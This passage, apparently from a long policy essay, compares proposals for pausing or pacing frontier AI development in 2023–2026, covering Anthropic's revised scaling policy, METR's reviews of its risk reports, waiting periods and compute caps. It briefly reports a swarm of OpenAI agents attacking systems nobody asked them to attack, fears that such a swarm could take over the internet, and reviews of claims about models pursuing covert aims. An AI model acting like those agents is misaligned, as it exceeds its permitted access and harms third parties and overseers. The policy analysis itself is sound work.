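Staff at Conjecture, an AI company in London, objected in 2023 that a promise to stop later makes continuing now look acceptable. Karnofsky has since replied to similar criticism that he never saw much political will for an immediate halt, and that one in 2023 would have sacrificed a lot of safety research while preventing almost no catastrophic risk. He thinks the practice of testing for dangers and adding protections to match has changed what companies do and become part of the law. Anthropic likewise points to rules in California,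 New York and the European Union that require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But requiring developers to publish a framework falls far short of requiring them to stop, so lawmakers have adopted the testing and reporting and largely left out the pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's record is the best test so far of whether a company will keep such a promise. In its original policy, as quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if their abilities outran its safety measures. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did, although Karnofsky says Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it if rivals made no similar promise.

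The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help amateurs make weapons, so it switched on the stricter protections its policy required, known as ASL-3. They included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy.

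But Anthropic also changed the terms. In October 2024 it downgraded one tripwire, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance. In the same month that it switched on the stricter protections, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required them to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Each change may have been sensible, but a rival could not easily have told whether Anthropic had made it for good reasons or for convenience.

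On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the tripwire for AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out what the company thinks every leading developer should do at each level of capability. Anthropic said of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

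Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

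The second promise is a written version of an assurance game, in which each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to. If two companies adopted the same clause, each could wait for the other to go first. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by making its precautions easy for others to see. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but rivals cannot count on it to do so.

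Karnofsky led the rewrite and gave several reasons for it. The next level of protections would have had to withstand attacks by states, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing for years or something close to it. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant tripwires within two years. Karnofsky thought pausing alone would not have made the world safer, because some companies not far behind would have treated it as an opportunity. In the two-company game, such companies get more from racing even if they are certain the other will stop. He also thought a pause would not have raised the alarm, because Anthropic could not have shown the public that the risk was high.

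He also thought that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a model had reached one of the higher tripwires could do the company enormous damage, and while working under the policy he felt great pressure to find that it had not. This was the temptation in the $10 billion example, though he didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, also lists this perverse incentive among the reasons for the change.

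Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the commitments the company had abandoned included one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Another critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had described the policy as a way for the company to bind itself in advance. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people that impression, but says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies.

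Anthropic kept its promise when the protections were within its means, but withdrew the unconditional part before that part would have required a long halt. Anthropic is only one company, but it was the first to publish such a policy and had staff who believed in it, so a less committed company would probably have done no better.

### METR's reviews

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviewed parts of the August 2026 report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. That claim rests partly on the argument, made in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company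 conceded that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed, and that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grew. The argument may therefore not hold for later models.

The October review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

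For a second review, of the risk that AI will speed up AI research, METR had much more access, including to extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) directly disputes whether the "if" had been met. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So an expert group with privileged access could not settle whether a model had reached the threshold. American and Soviet scientists had the same trouble with explosions near 150 kilotons, even though they had an agreed unit of measurement, which AI evaluators lack.

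Anthropic also keeps changing its thresholds. It clarified the one for AI research in April, revised the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May, and listed updates to both in its August report. But the company let METR publish its disagreement. Karnofsky had predicted that it would be easier to be honest once an unwelcome finding no longer obliged the company to stop. If he is right, companies may have to choose between testing candidly and letting the results halt their work, unless someone else runs the tests.

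### Stopping when a safety case fails

Some people in the AI industry now favour reversing the burden of proof. Before releasing a model, a company would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found it unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns. At least on paper, this resolves the ambiguity that undermined Anthropic's tripwires, because the company would have to stop when nobody can show whether its model is dangerous, whereas an ordinary if-then commitment would let it carry on.

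Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, does not expect this to work in practice. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Companies would probably carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval, and auditors might treat some companies more leniently than others.

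Westover adds that even perfect audits would not remove some dangers. Spies could steal a company's methods before it had released anything, or even built a dangerous model. A company that waits for its safety case to fail may also be less able to stop in time than it thinks. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that says it will stop once things become dangerous. A company that stops now makes a real sacrifice, which gives rivals evidence that it is serious. In the two-company game, that evidence raises *p*, each side's confidence that the other will stop.

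An if-then commitment may give rivals little they can check. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because he thinks companies can build AI safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That condition is a change in his company's beliefs, which outsiders cannot test for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's promise and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious.

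The best argument for stopping late is that companies could make better use of a pause once they had more capable AI. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a worldwide pause lasting decades, but also wants a plan in case nobody can arrange one. In that case, the leading safety-minded companies could pause together only for as long as their lead over everyone else lasted. They could use a six-month lead only once, and Alexander would have them do so at the last moment, when AI on the brink of superintelligence could help with safety research. Westover accepts a version of this argument for security, since better models might help companies protect their systems. But the plan requires companies to recognise the last moment when it comes, and METR's second review suggests that they may not recognise it.

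People could also argue over the numbers in Westover's own stopgaps, such as the length of a waiting period before companies may use new models for AI research. Irving instead proposes that one leading company stop its work on new capabilities now, move the staff to safety research and products, and start training again if the others do not follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, so it would not have to negotiate a definition first. Rivals would see it make a real sacrifice, and it would risk only the lead it lost while waiting. It would still have to decide how long to wait and what to accept as a pause by another company.

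## Slowing by degrees: the 2026 pacing proposals compared with a stop

No leading AI company adopted the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but in summer 2026 their leaders began asking for ways to slow down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or briefly pause development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

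In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total has since reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but it does not ask anyone to slow down.

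John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, but signatories gave up little by signing. People who wanted a way to slow AI development in a distant emergency could sign alongside people who wanted to slow it immediately.

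*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, went further and said that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the start of the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

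Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been wasted because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed with him within hours. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter. It probably helped that Amodei's proposal let companies keep training models and didn't put a number on the slowdown.

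### What the companies promised

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step.

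Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The leaders had endorsed a slowdown, but Anthropic and OpenAI had promised only evaluators. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, though they could later help rivals check whether a company was keeping to a limit. Ten days before the essay, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

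Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs that requirement with the threat of large fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's engineers earn will eventually apply for a job there, and one whom the industry pays as well as those engineers is hardly independent. Karpf also complained that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that the company could revise them when they got in its way. Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier promise to pause gives that complaint some force, though the company did let METR publish an unwelcome review.

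### A waiting period

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of AI development. He acknowledged that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model might build its successor without human intervention or understanding. There is no natural boundary between the two, so he proposed to create one with a delay. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

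During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Suppose it lets them work 80 per cent as fast as the new one would. In 60 days they do 48 days' worth of work, so they lose 12 days. The losses add up over successive models, and they grow if each model helps more than the last.

Members of the AI Futures Project have estimated the total effect with their model of AI progress. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from wide distributions. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks, with other research continuing, would add only two or three days of delay.

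Using the group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The longer delay is about a third of a year, less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only a significant gain in capabilities. A company could improve its models in small steps and argue that no single step was significant, so the real delay might be shorter.

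The forecasts behind these figures are sensitive to their assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI is slow to learn one research skill, judging whether a measured improvement has any real value. If that skill improves at the pace the AI Futures model assumes, the variant predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that pace, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times the delay anybody expects from a 60-day wait.

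### A cap on computing for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the AI Futures Project's other main limit. From January 2027, a company could use no more than 15 per cent of its computing power to improve capabilities. The rest would go to uses such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that the cap would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration that might follow once AI can improve itself. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

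In their example, an uncapped company uses about 66 per cent of its computing power to improve capabilities, so a 15 per cent cap would leave researchers with less than a quarter of what they had. But because the cap is a share of the total, the amount it allows grows as the company buys more chips. If computing power grows by 180 per cent a year, the rate in ronbodkin's model, capability research would have as much as before in about 17 months. Westover suggests avoiding this by fixing the limit at 10 per cent of the computing power companies have at the end of 2026.

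To enforce the cap, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, and suggest counting any work that improves capabilities even as a side effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the proposal, concedes that the basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, for example by renting computing power elsewhere or labelling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capability research might really be using 21.

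Safety research can also get more computing power without any slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a lab that can take this power from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the baseline case, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by no more than one additional percentage point. A company could take computing power from customers without falling behind, so it wouldn't have to trust its rivals, though its customers would suffer. But the regulator in the model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so the model does not compare these measures with a long halt.

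### Too many numbers

The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), suggested that companies should use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they would publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities, a third of what Larsen and Dean proposed in November. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) also proposed 25 per cent for safety, but based the figure on the share of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. Its commitment would take effect only when models reached a set score on an index of capabilities.

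| Proposal | Limit |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August | At least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| Lifland and colleagues, alternative | Models must be at least 9 months old before use in AI research |
| Larsen and Dean, November | At most 15% of computing for improving capabilities |
| ptd, November | At least 25% of computing for safety by a set capability score |
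| Westover, November | Models must be at least 6 months old before use in AI research |
| Amodei, November | A wait of 60–90 days before use in AI research |

Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, so California might choose 180 days even if Congress settled on 60. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his passage on state laws with approval.

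Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means", and that opponents therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they don't. Participants in the 2023 debate had the same trouble with "pause". Leicht sorts the proposals into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and limits on the amount of progress at one time. He thinks pacing over the long run will require all three, in sequence. Limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on, but they seem fairly easy to game.

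Companies would prefer different limits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested moving some of his company's computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht notes that cynics might say this is because Meta is better at selling mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A percentage cap also lets a company with twice as many chips do twice as much research. Unequal payoffs like these made it hard for the students choosing between X and Y to make the same choice.

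A complete stop is the only option on this scale that needs no fine judgement. Lifland and colleagues list a temporary pause first because it is relatively simple to enforce. Companies could, for example, be required to use all of their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would no longer need to tell safety research from capability research, because both would have stopped. The drawback is that, without safety research, the time gained would do little for safety.

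*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes a similar point about international agreements. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers a simple halt easier to design than a system that also approves further progress. Approving progress would need an international body that could evaluate models, probably without making countries share their secrets. But if the halt could not hold for long, countries would soon have to design that body anyway.

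### Whether America can afford to slow down

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI. He argued in September that coordinated pacing could provide more time without giving up America's lead. In practice, that condition limits the slowdown to what the lead allows. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the lead is large enough to leave room for reasonable precautions, and that America has other ways to hold China back.

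Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. The AI Futures Project would therefore have America follow the early pause he favours by trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The threat to resume gives China a reason to sign if it prefers a joint slowdown to a race. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal.

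In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. If China has one unit and puts half into research, America can match that and still have 8.5 units for other uses, 17 times what China has left. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could therefore slow down considerably and still keep up. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall, since safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

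If Parrack is right, trust matters less. In the two-company game, a side that stops alone gets 0. Suppose that a country with a large advantage could slow down alone and still get 2, as much as from a joint race. If *p* is the chance that the other side slows down too, slowing would bring 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, against 2 + *p* for racing, so slowing would be better whenever *p* was above zero. This doesn't hold for a complete stop, because a country that does no research will eventually lose its lead however many chips it has. For a leader who thinks the winner takes everything, racing is still the better choice.

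The advantage also has to last. Parrack concedes that it depends partly on export controls, and that the lead in research means little if China can copy or steal American models. Parrack sees this risk as another reason for pacing, which would give labs time to improve their security.

According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with rival governments is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit on self-improvement. This ranking partly supports the argument for clean lines, because the easiest agreement is a plain prohibition and the hardest is a matter of degree. But the prohibition would also require the least of the parties. As a precedent for the speed limit, Amodei cites the Cold War treaties that capped the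 number of missiles.

### Choosing a line or wanting to keep it

Backers of the competing proposals are flexible, so choosing a limit is less of an obstacle than the number of proposals makes it look. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. They would ideally have both, but would push for whichever was significantly more feasible. A company can also adopt a limit before the others choose one, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day limit.

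The greater difficulty seems to be getting companies to want to keep a limit that hurts their business. ABC News listed competition and profit among the obstacles, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its listing while it worked on safety. The vagueness of "pacing" helped to hide this difficulty, because the company leaders could endorse it in September without setting a figure. The diplomats who wrote the 1974 limit on nuclear tests also left the figure blank, but Nixon and Brezhnev had to fill it in before they could sign.

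Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. If a court accepted this argument, public statements that helped rivals settle on a focal point could count as an agreement. Altman had said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and a company acting alone does not need one.

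A government could remove the legal risk and bind every American company at once. President Trump at first pushed back against calls for a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In December Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines limits how fast the companies develop AI.

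Leicht expects Congress or the White House to want to limit the speed of AI development soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has worked out a sophisticated limit by then, he thinks officials will impose a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or two or telling the labs' chief executives that recursive self-improvement is banned.
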